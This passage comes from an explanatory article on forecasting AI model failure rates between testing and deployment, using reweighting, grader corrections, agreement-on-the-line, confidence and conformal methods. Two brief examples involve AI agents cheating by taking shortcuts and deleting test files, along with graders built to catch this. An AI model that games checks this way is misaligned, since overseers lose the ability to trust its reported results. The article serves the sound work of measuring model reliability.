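If the company's requests are longer because of the plug-in, reweighting by length forecasts a failure rate of 7.3% when the true rate is still 1.9%. Many of the long requests are easy tasks with a file attached, so the test's 10% failure rate for long requests doesn't apply to them. If the requests are longer because the tasks are harder, reweighting by length gives a forecast that is too low, because the company's requests are harder than test requests of the same length. The company also needs a measure of difficulty, and could use the time an engineer would need for each task.

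More data on length cannot settle which diagram is right, because the same observed data can be compatible with two diagrams that require different formulas, as Pearl and Bareinboim show. Someone has to find out about the plug-in. In general, a set of recorded variables is enough to carry the test result over if holding them fixed blocks every path from S to the outcome. Each arrow left out of the diagram is an assumption. An analyst who knows nothing about the new setting would have to draw an arrow from an S to every variable, and then nothing would carry over from the test.

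Sometimes an easy measurement in the new setting can replace a new experiment. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a drug affects a disease partly by changing a biological marker, and the new population differs only in how the marker responds to the drug. Researchers can take the effect at each level of the marker from the original trial and weight it by how common that level is among people who take the drug in the new population. This works if no unrecorded factor influences both the marker and who takes the drug. Similarly, suppose a prompt reduces cheating partly by making agents ask permission before they use a shortcut. If the company's agents differ from the test's only in how often they ask, the company can count the requests for permission without detecting any cheating.

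A company that can record only a few variables should choose those that affect failures rather than those that differ most visibly between the test and deployment, which may be irrelevant. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) compared the two strategies by simulating 5,000 datasets in each of three settings. Adding every cause of the outcome gave the most accurate estimates in all three. Adding a variable that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome introduced no bias, but it made the estimates noisier. The statistical models in the simulation had the correct form, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

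The variables needed also depend on the measure, as in Colnet and colleagues' simulation. In an invented trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline, Mehrotra and colleagues needed only blood pressure data to carry over the difference in risk, but they also needed data on a gene to carry over the risk ratio.

There is little practical experience with these methods, even in medicine. In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) found 64 studies that had used an effect estimated in one population to calculate the effect in another. Of these, 44 mainly introduced new methods, and only 20 used existing ones to answer a practical question. Nine of the 20 had complete treatment and outcome data for the new population, which researchers need to check the forecast.

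### Changes in how the inputs are recorded

The logs can make it look as if the users have changed even when they haven't. Suppose the company's logging tool starts cutting off every request after 200 characters, so long requests look short. Reweighting would then forecast a failure rate of 1% for model C, although the true rate is still 7.3%.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the damage from such errors. Their model predicted which subscribers would leave a music streaming service. In one scenario users became less active. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of users, whose behaviour had not changed. They forecast the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed leavers and false alarms. Besides reweighting, they tried optimal transport, a method that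 assumes the users and their outcomes are the same and only the recorded values have moved. The table gives the average error of each forecast:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost perfect when behaviour changed, but worse than making no adjustment when the recording changed. Active users with a false zero were unlikely to leave, but reweighting treated them like the truly inactive users in the labelled data.

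Leest and colleagues' remedy is to reproduce the known fault in the labelled data, then reweight using only the fields the fault did not affect. When they introduced missing data into the streaming records, this method's forecasts of the model's accuracy were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The remedy works best when engineers have identified the faults, and it can miss other changes. In a 12-week illustration, it failed to forecast a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. The drop occurred even without the artificial faults, and its cause is unknown. The tests also used conventional prediction models on tables of data, where a field is easier to check than the meaning of a written request.

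### Bounding the effect of unrecorded differences

No company can record everything that affects failures. With language models, the problem is worse because a program has to reduce each text to a list of numbers before it can compare the test with deployment, and the reduction loses information. Facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, are missing too. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a limit on how far such omissions can distort a forecast:

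error in the forecast ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

| Ingredient | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error when predicting failures from the recorded features | Data |
| ν | Square root of the average squared weight, which grows as overlap gets worse | Data |
| C_Y | Its square is the share of the remaining variation in failures that the omitted features would explain | Assumption |
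| C_D | Its square is the proportional increase in the average squared weight if the omitted features were included | Assumption |
| ρ | How closely the omitted features' effects on failures and on the weights go together, at most 1 | Assumption |

For model C, with 30% short requests in deployment, σ is 0.134 and ν is 2.24 (the square root of 5), so σ × ν is 0.30. If the omitted features would explain a tenth of the remaining variation in failures and raise the average squared weight by a tenth, then with ρ at its maximum of 1, the forecast of 7.3% could be wrong by 3 percentage points in either direction, before any sampling error. The possible error from unrecorded differences is larger when the recorded differences are larger. If the company's mix had matched the test's, ν would be 1 and the same omissions could cause an error of only 1.3 points.

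Lin and colleagues tested the bound on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using MATH, school competition problems that the model had probably seen in training. They used two altered versions of MATH as the deployment inputs, one with different surface details, such as the numbers, and one that required different logic to solve. A standard adjustment that combines reweighting with a prediction of the model's errors was too optimistic on both versions, and further off when the logic had changed.

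Assuming stronger omitted features made the bound's worst case worse, until it matched the model's actual performance. This is weak evidence that the bound would work as a forecast, because a worst case that keeps getting worse will eventually match any disappointing result, and knowing where to stop required the true scores.

In the comparison of text representations, most of the older and simpler ones showed almost perfect overlap between the original problems and those with changed logic, while GPT-4.1's own representation showed a large difference. An analyst who checked overlap with a simple representation would have wrongly concluded that the test covered the new problems well, because the representation failed to capture what was new about them.

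Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values for the assumed quantities by deleting a recorded feature and measuring how much it would have mattered. The results can vary widely. In two further experiments, they trained models to guard against the worst case and varied the product ρ × C_Y × C_D. The best value was about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a new website and about 0.8 for judging the tone of sentences when the writer's intention was unrecorded. For model C, those values would allow errors of about 2 and 24 points. The bound is useful to a company that can defend a value near the low end, but at the high end it barely narrows the forecast.

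### Two ways to correct a grader's count

Reweighting uses failure rates from the test. A company can also run a grader on its own outputs in deployment and count how many it flags as failures. But graders make mistakes, so the company has to correct the count using what it learned about those mistakes in the test, where it had ground truth. Suppose a test of 1,000 outputs gave these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
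|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

In deployment, the grader flags 30% of outputs. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI-generated data in economics, describes two assumptions that the company could use to correct this figure.

Outcome stability means that a flag is as likely to be right as it was in the test. There, 64% of flagged outputs and 2.3% of the others were failures. The corrected failure rate is

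0.30 × 64% + 0.70 × 2.3% = 21%.

Measurement stability means that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates, flagging 80% of failures and 5% of correct outputs. If r is the true failure rate, then

30% = 80% × r + 5% × (1 − r), which gives r = 33%.

The same test and the same number of flags therefore give a failure rate of 21% or 33%, depending on the correction. The two corrections agree when the grader flags the same share of outputs in deployment as in the test, 12.5%, and their estimates differ more as the share moves away from that figure. If failures have become more common and the grader works as before, a larger share of its flags will be right. At a true failure rate of 33%, that share would be 89%, so the assumption of outcome stability would be false.

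Dell and Rambachan recommend choosing between measurement stability and outcome stability by asking how the flag is produced. Measurement stability is plausible when the outcome produces the signal, as when burning crops produce smoke that a satellite detects. A grader that looks for deleted test files is similar, because the deletion leaves a trace wherever it happens, though a new version of the grader or a new log format could still break the assumption. Outcome stability is plausible when someone built the score to predict the outcome, as with a poverty score based on phone records. A score that estimates the risk of failure from the task description, before the agent starts, is closer to this case. Outcome stability would break if anything made failures more common in deployment among tasks with the same score.

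The share of outputs flagged in deployment can sometimes rule out measurement stability. If the grader flagged only 3% of outputs, measurement stability would imply a negative failure rate, so unless the sample was small, the grader's error rates must have changed. Outcome stability can't be ruled out this way, because the failure rate it implies always falls between 2.3% and 64%. Dell and Rambachan note that existing benchmarks measure how much accuracy falls in new settings but not whether either kind of stability holds. The company can avoid choosing between the two assumptions by having people mark a random sample of deployment outputs. Estimates based on a model's own confidence depend on a similar assumption, that a given level of confidence means the same thing in both settings.

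The correction can also fail when the model changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) lists the assumptions needed to calibrate a grader on one model's replies and then use it on another's. The analyst needs ground truth for a small random sample of the first model's replies, and the grader must not change. The first model must also have had some chance of giving any reply that the second might give, which is overlap applied to outputs instead of inputs. Finally, the calibrated grader's errors must average zero on the second model's replies, which the analyst can check by auditing some of them.

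### Drift over time

No test contains next year's requests, so the overlap between test and deployment inputs is always incomplete. A company can only assume that future requests will resemble recent ones or continue a trend. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how quickly test results go out of date. They ran 19 open-source models, counting variants with and without extended reasoning, on 12 datasets of dated items, including news questions, patents, court cases and software vulnerabilities. The longest series covered 21 years. The models stayed fixed, so any change in a score came from the items.

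The older the scores were, the less accurately they predicted a given year's scores. The direction of the drift varied. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at matching citations to sources when the scientific papers were more recent, but better at answering questions about more recent news.

Thomas and colleagues then compared ways to forecast the next score. The usual practice is to average all past results. They also tried using only the latest score, and Chronos-2, a general-purpose model for forecasting trends. The table gives the average errors in percentage points, with a separate column for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its maintainers regularly update:

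| Forecast | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month, 10 datasets | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

The errors on LiveCodeBench are much larger, possibly in part because models had seen some older problems in training. But the latest score still beat the average by 49% when Thomas and colleagues forecast only the months after each model's training data ended. Their results probably understate drift in deployment, because the instructions and the marking method stayed the same. In a company, the users, the software and the standard for a good answer can all change as well.

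Old results can also produce the wrong ranking. Thomas and colleagues forecast model performance on a dataset of scientific papers for 11 years. Based on average past scores, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was predicted to be the best model in every year, but the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best in 10 of them. Llama had done better on the older papers, and scores from those years continued to dominate the average.

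But a better rate forecast does not always give a better rank forecast. If next month's items are harder for every model, a method that predicts this will improve all the rate forecasts and leave the ranking unchanged. In the monthly data, using the latest score cut the average error by 20% compared with using the average of past scores, but by only 3% once Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all the models shared. The latest score was also worse than the average of past scores at picking the best model. Chronos-2 still had a 23% smaller error than the average of past scores after the same adjustment, and it picked the best model more often.

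## Predicting accuracy on new data, with and without an answer key

Reweighting works only if the company knows what differs between the test and deployment. Another approach is to ignore the causes and look at how the scores of many models change together. Miller, Taori and colleagues did this for image recognition in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They tested each one on unseen images from the collection it had learned from, and on new images that differed in some way.

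On the probit scale, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100, the two accuracies often fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + intercept

The slope and intercept depend on the two collections of images but are the same for every model. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line accounts for:

| Original images | New images | Models | R² |
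|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
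| Wildlife photos from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Training longer, adding images or changing settings moved a model along the line without shifting the line itself. Older theory gave no reason to expect this, because it only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, and that limit was loose whenever the new data differed much from the old.

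### What a straight line preserves

Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.4, and two models have original accuracies of 95% and 90%:

| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| The same on the probit scale | 1.645 | 1.282 |
| Multiplied by 0.9, minus 0.4 | 1.080 | 0.753 |
| New accuracy | 86% | 77% |
| Failure rate, original and new | 5%, then 14% | 10%, then 23% |

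The ranking stays the same, as it does with any positive slope. But the failure ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6 and the odds ratio from 2.1 to 1.8, while the difference grows from 5 points to almost 9. A constant probit shift would require a slope of 1. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports slopes between 0.76 and 0.95 and intercepts between −0.31 and −0.16 for six changes of image data where the line fitted well.

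A company that can mark some of its own work could fit such a line by running several models on the same sample of tasks, having people mark the outputs, and comparing each model's test accuracy with its deployment accuracy. It could then forecast a new model's deployment accuracy from its test score alone.

This works less well for models with similar accuracy. If two models score 95% and 94.5% in the test, the line above puts them about one point apart in deployment. A deviation of 0.05 from the line on the probit scale could reverse their order. Such a deviation is possible even when R² is high, because R² describes the fit across models of very different accuracy.

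The new model may also belong on a different line. On the wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet models not trained further on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the new collection than the main line predicted. Developers pretrain today's language models on huge, mostly undisclosed collections, so a company can't assume that its candidates share a line.

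### Why the points line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which two classes of image are two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier is a flat boundary between them. If each cloud's centre is a distance m from the boundary and its spread is σ, the accuracy is Φ(m / σ), which is m / σ on the probit scale.

Suppose the new images multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ. Accuracy on the probit scale becomes αm / (γσ), so the slope is α / γ for every classifier. If the clouds move 10% closer together and keep their spread, the slope is 0.9. The centres may also move in a random direction, but this hardly affects accuracy, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary.

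This can only be part of the explanation, because it gives an intercept of about zero and all six lines above had negative intercepts. It does account for one exception, the R² of only 0.44 that Miller and colleagues found after adding equal noise in all directions to CIFAR-10. The explanation requires the spread to grow by the same factor in every direction, and equal noise breaks that condition because real images vary far more in some directions than in others. When the noise varied in the same pattern as the images, R² was 0.93.

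The argument also holds only if the change in the data is unrelated to the model. Someone who knows the model can choose a change that hurts it in particular.

### When the line bends or slopes downwards

Sometimes accuracy on the original data has no linear relationship with accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. A buyer who compared two of these models on the original images would have learned almost nothing about which would be more accurate at the new hospital.

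A relation can also be precise but curved. Suppose most cats in the training photos are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. A model can do well by recognising the background, but it will then fail on cats in gardens. The link between cats and indoor scenes is a spurious correlation: it helps in the training data but has nothing to do with being a cat.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) studied this by training 500 models on each of six datasets. A typical training set contained 90% majority cases, such as indoor cats, and 10% minority cases, while the new test had equal numbers of both. A model that relies more on the background can score higher than another model on the original mix but lower on the new one, just as model C beat model D only when most requests were short.

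Liang and colleagues found a crescent-shaped relation between accuracy on the majority and accuracy on the minority in the three datasets with spurious correlations. Along part of the curve, models that were better on the majority were consistently worse on the minority. The relation stayed curved on the probit scale, whereas it became straight on that scale in the other three datasets, where the minority was rare but the background did not predict the label.

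To check the cause, they kept the number of training images at 10,000 and varied only the strength of the spurious correlation. The relation curved more as the correlation got stronger.

Wrong labels in the training data can make the line slope downwards. A large network can fit every training example, but it can fit the mislabelled ones only by memorising details irrelevant to the task. This does little harm while new cases resemble the old ones, but when the irrelevant details change, the model's answers change too.

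Sanyal, Hu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) with more than 400 models trained on satellite images. They linked the labels to each image's region and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised the corrupted labels, higher accuracy on the original data went with lower accuracy on the new data. The relation was positive when they left the labels unchanged, and weaker but still positive among models that had not fully memorised the corrupted labels, for instance because training had stopped early.

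For a simple linear classifier, they prove that under certain conditions the chance of an error on a case it originally got right is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(w₁d − C/k)² / (2s²w₂²).

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and w₁ and w₂ are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. In the new data, those features are shifted against the right answer by an average of d, with spread s. C is the largest margin by which the classifier originally got a case right. If w₁, w₂ and s are all 1, d is 0.5 and C is 10, the chance of an error is at least 71% with 40 irrelevant features and over 99.9% with 100.

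More training data can make this worse. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a bigger dataset contains more mistakes to memorise. In a synthetic experiment with wrong labels, adding data raised accuracy on the original data and lowered it on new data.

A 50% corruption rate is extreme, so the satellite experiment shows only that a downward line is possible. But Teney, Oh and colleagues found downward relations without adding any wrong labels, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten networks trained on the tissue images and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the random starting point and the length of training. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on images from the original hospitals did worse on images from the new one. They also found some downward relations in four of five other datasets.

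Earlier studies could miss this downward pattern because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with the longest training, the pattern disappeared from their own data. A developer choosing among versions of one model therefore can't rely on a line fitted to different models, because the version with the best test score may be the worst in deployment.

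The evidence on language models is mixed as well. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, on several new datasets during fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular task. They asked whether a model that did better on one new dataset than its original accuracy predicted would also do better on another. The answer depended on the model, even for the same two datasets. Marking a model's outputs on one kind of new work may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

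### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Without an answer key for deployment, the company can't fit the line at all. It can still see the model's outputs, and often how confident the model was in each. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence. It has three steps:

1. Give each output a confidence score s. This can be the probability of the model's top answer, or the sum of p × log p over all the answers, which is higher when the model puts most of its probability on a few of them.
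2. In the test, find the threshold t at which the share of outputs with s < t equals the failure rate.
3. In deployment, use the share of outputs with s < t as the forecast failure rate.

Suppose a model fails on 80 of 1,000 test questions, and 80 of its answers have confidence below 0.62. In deployment, 210 of 1,000 answers have confidence below 0.62, so the forecast failure rate is 21%. The method works only if the number of answers below 0.62 matches the number of wrong answers both in the test and in deployment, but they don't have to be the same answers.

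Garg and colleagues adjusted all the confidence scores to match accuracy on the original data, then compared the forecasts with the true accuracies. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for these forecasts and for two simpler methods. One uses the model's average confidence as its estimate of accuracy, and the other uses how often two separately trained copies disagree as its estimate of the failure rate.

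| New data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Objects, familiar subtypes | 10.3 | 16.1 | 16.6 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

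The forecasts were much worse when the new data contained subtypes that the training data lacked, such as a new breed of dog. This is the same overlap problem, and the model's confidence only partly corrects for it. If a company can have people grade even 200 random outputs, it will usually get a better estimate. At a true failure rate of 20%, that sample would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

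Garg and colleagues also worked out a case in which the method is exactly right. In it, a classifier uses one reliable feature and one spurious feature, and the only change in the new data is how often the spurious feature misleads the classifier. If the clearest cases also disappear from the new data, the method overestimates accuracy. The method is also harder to apply to language-model agents, because a long run has no single probability attached to it.

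### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek and colleagues use the agreement between models instead of their confidence. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, so measuring it requires no answer key. Across many pairs of neural networks, they found that agreement on new data followed a straight line when plotted against agreement on the original data, again on the probit scale, if accuracy did too, and was scattered if accuracy was scattered. When both followed lines, the lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

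A company could use this in four steps:

1. Run several models on the test and on deployment inputs, and calculate the agreement of every pair on each.
2. Fit a line to the agreements on the probit scale.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the forecast is unreliable.
4. Apply the line's slope and intercept to each model's test accuracy.

Suppose one pair agrees on 92% of test inputs and 80.6% of deployment inputs, and another pair agrees on 85% and 70.3%. The line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.4. A model with 95% test accuracy would then have a forecast deployment accuracy of 86%, as in the earlier example, but nobody had to mark any deployment outputs.

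This version uses only the line. Baek and colleagues' more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses how much each model agrees with the others in deployment. For every pair of models, it sets

average of the two new accuracies = new agreement + slope × (average of the two original accuracies − original agreement),

with every term on the probit scale. It then finds the new accuracies that best fit all the pairs together. A model that agrees with the others less than the line predicts gets a lower forecast. The method needs at least three models, because two models give one equation with two unknowns.

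| New data | Slope (R²), accuracy | Slope (R²), agreement | Error of ALine-D | Error of thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new collection | 0.95 (0.997) | 0.97 (0.993) | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, new collection | 0.77 (0.999) | 0.84 (0.996) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Satellite images | 0.95 (0.998) | 0.95 (0.995) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.37 (0.263) | 0.38 (0.226) | 5.5 | 11.9 |
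| Wildlife in new places | 0.70 (0.738) | 0.41 (0.424) | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The errors are averages, in percentage points. In the last two rows, a company could have seen from the low R² for agreement that it shouldn't trust the forecast. Thresholded confidence provides no such check. The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. For older methods such as random forests, the two lines had different slopes.

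*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to large pretrained models, including language models. Copies of one pretrained model differ very little after light fine-tuning, so they keep giving the same answers on new data even when those answers are wrong. As a result, agreement hardly falls and the forecast is too optimistic.

The paper tried three ways to make the copies differ: starting the final layer from random values, shuffling the training data, and training on different samples of the data. Only random final layers reliably brought the agreement line close to the accuracy line. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score:

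| New data | Random final layer | Shuffled data | Different samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photos | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The language results in the table come from GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, which are very small by today's standards. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuned language models from different pretraining runs could also fall on the same line, a case closer to that of a company comparing several products. But all of these tasks have short answers that a program can compare. Two agents can both fix a bug correctly with different code, so the company would first have to decide what counts as agreement.

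### Why no method can be guaranteed

Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates its customer service model. Customers ask the same questions as before, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. Every answer that promises a refund after 20 days is now wrong. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs will forecast the old accuracy, because neither has changed. Several models that had learned the old rule would also still give matching answers.

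Garg and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited test data and unlimited unmarked data from deployment, the accuracy of an arbitrary model in deployment can be worked out only if the assumptions about how deployment differs from the test leave exactly one possible relation between inputs and right answers. Every method therefore depends on some such assumption, whether or not its users know what it is. Leest and colleagues note that most methods assume that, for a given kind of input, each answer is right as often as it was before. The refund example breaks this assumption.

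Garg and colleagues also give an example in which two common assumptions both fit everything the tester can observe but imply different failure rates. These assumptions are general versions of outcome stability and measurement stability, which Dell and Rambachan use to correct a grader's count.

The successes above are thus evidence about the datasets in those studies. A company can rely on these results to the extent that its work has changed in a similar way.

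### When models share mistakes

Two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly agree on 60% of them if they never fail on the same question. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68%. If they always fail on the same questions, they agree on 100%. Accuracy can therefore be inferred from agreement only if the overlap between mistakes follows the same pattern in deployment as in the test.

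In Liang and colleagues' datasets with spurious correlations, the models had learned the same misleading cue, so they made the same mistakes on minority cases. Their agreement was therefore higher than their accuracy, and a forecast based on it would have been consistently too high. In the datasets without spurious correlations, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement on new data can even rise while the models are consistently wrong.

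Language models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. If that continues, agreement between models will become a worse guide to their accuracy as they improve.

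The pattern extends beyond questions with a few fixed answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

Shared mistakes also make it risky to use a majority vote as an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A company that marked its models against the vote would use the wrong answer for almost one question in six and penalise any model that got those questions right, so the best model could lose its top ranking.

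### Which signs of correct code survive a change of setting

Software companies would like to know which of an agent's programs are wrong without testing them all. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared six ways to predict this for two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and was then asked, yes or no, whether each one was correct. The predictors had two targets: whether the program was correct and whether the model's answer was right.

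The simplest signal is the model's confidence in its answer. Another comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct. A causal probe uses only a small part of those activations, which researchers find by copying values from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes.

Campos and colleagues scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They trained predictors on the puzzles in LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. They also trained in one programming language and tested in another. These are the results for Qwen3-Coder:

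| Target and signal | LiveCodeBench | Moved to BigCodeBench | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program: confidence | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Program: probe | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Verdict: confidence | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Verdict: probe | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Verdict: causal probe | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

A probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.69 at predicting program correctness there, so most of the drop on that benchmark is not a failure to carry over. For the verdict, a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.64, so the drop to 0.48 is a real failure to carry over. No predictor of the verdict carried over reliably between benchmarks. The causal probe held up best in a new language for Qwen3-Coder but had no such advantage for gpt-oss.

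Even the signals that still worked mostly detected hard problems rather than incorrect programs. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem in a new language, the signals' scores for predicting correctness fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder in familiar languages, a probe that used only the problem, before the model wrote any code, did as well as one that used the program. A company could use such a signal to decide which tasks need testing, but not to choose between two solutions to one task. Because these scores measure only ranking, a signal's score could stay the same in deployment even if the threshold needed for a rate forecast changed.

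*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) found larger drops in accuracy when the fitting data changed. It looked for directions in a model's activations that separate correct from incorrect code. On BigCodeBench, these directions averaged 52% accuracy when fitted on that benchmark, 35% when fitted on another benchmark and 22% when fitted on synthetic examples.

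Campos and colleagues also tested whether agreement among several solutions by the same model, measured by how similar the model's activations were across them, predicted which problems it would solve. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, this did no better than chance, with a score of 0.50 against 0.88 for confidence. It did about as well as confidence on BigCodeBench.

Agreement has worked better for short answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used it to adjust models' confidence on mathematics problems, then tested the adjustment in other languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. However, the method's statistical guarantee no longer applied once the language changed.

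### Guaranteed answer sets and changed settings

Conformal prediction is the best-known way to get such a guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 90%. The share of sets that do contain it is the coverage. A common version works as follows:

1. For each of n test questions, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
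2. Sort these scores from low to high and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 questions, this is the 900th.
3. In deployment, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The coverage will be at least 90% on average, however poor the model is, because a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee requires the test and deployment scores to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. New kinds of question or a change in how the company runs the model can break this condition.

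In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied temperature and quantization while keeping the models and questions the same. Temperature controls how strongly a model's probability concentrates on its top answers. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A model gives five answers probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the second is correct. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The top answer rises to 78% and the correct answer falls to 12.5%, so the correct answer drops out of the set.

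Doula and Mühlhäuser measured coverage for eight small language models at a temperature of 0.5, with the models' numbers stored in four bits. They set the threshold with the same settings, then with each of 11 other combinations:

| Questions | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, difficult multiple choice | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
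| DBpedia-14, sorting texts by topic | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the share of sets without the right answer rose from about 10% to 36% on average, but on a fourth dataset, average coverage stayed within a few points of 90%. The size of the effect also depended on the model. On DBpedia-14, worst-case coverage averaged over deployment temperatures was 22% for one model and 89% for another. Two models with equal coverage in a test could therefore differ greatly in coverage after a change that doesn't involve users or tasks.

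Unlike a change in the questions, this problem is easy to fix if the company knows its deployment settings. It can rerun the test questions with those settings and calculate a new threshold, without marking any deployment outputs. If the settings may change without notice, it can calculate a threshold for each plausible combination and use the largest. Using the largest threshold brought coverage back to at least 90% for nearly every model and dataset, but it made the sets larger. It protects only against the settings the company included, and not against new kinds of question.

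## How failures change as tasks become harder, longer and messier

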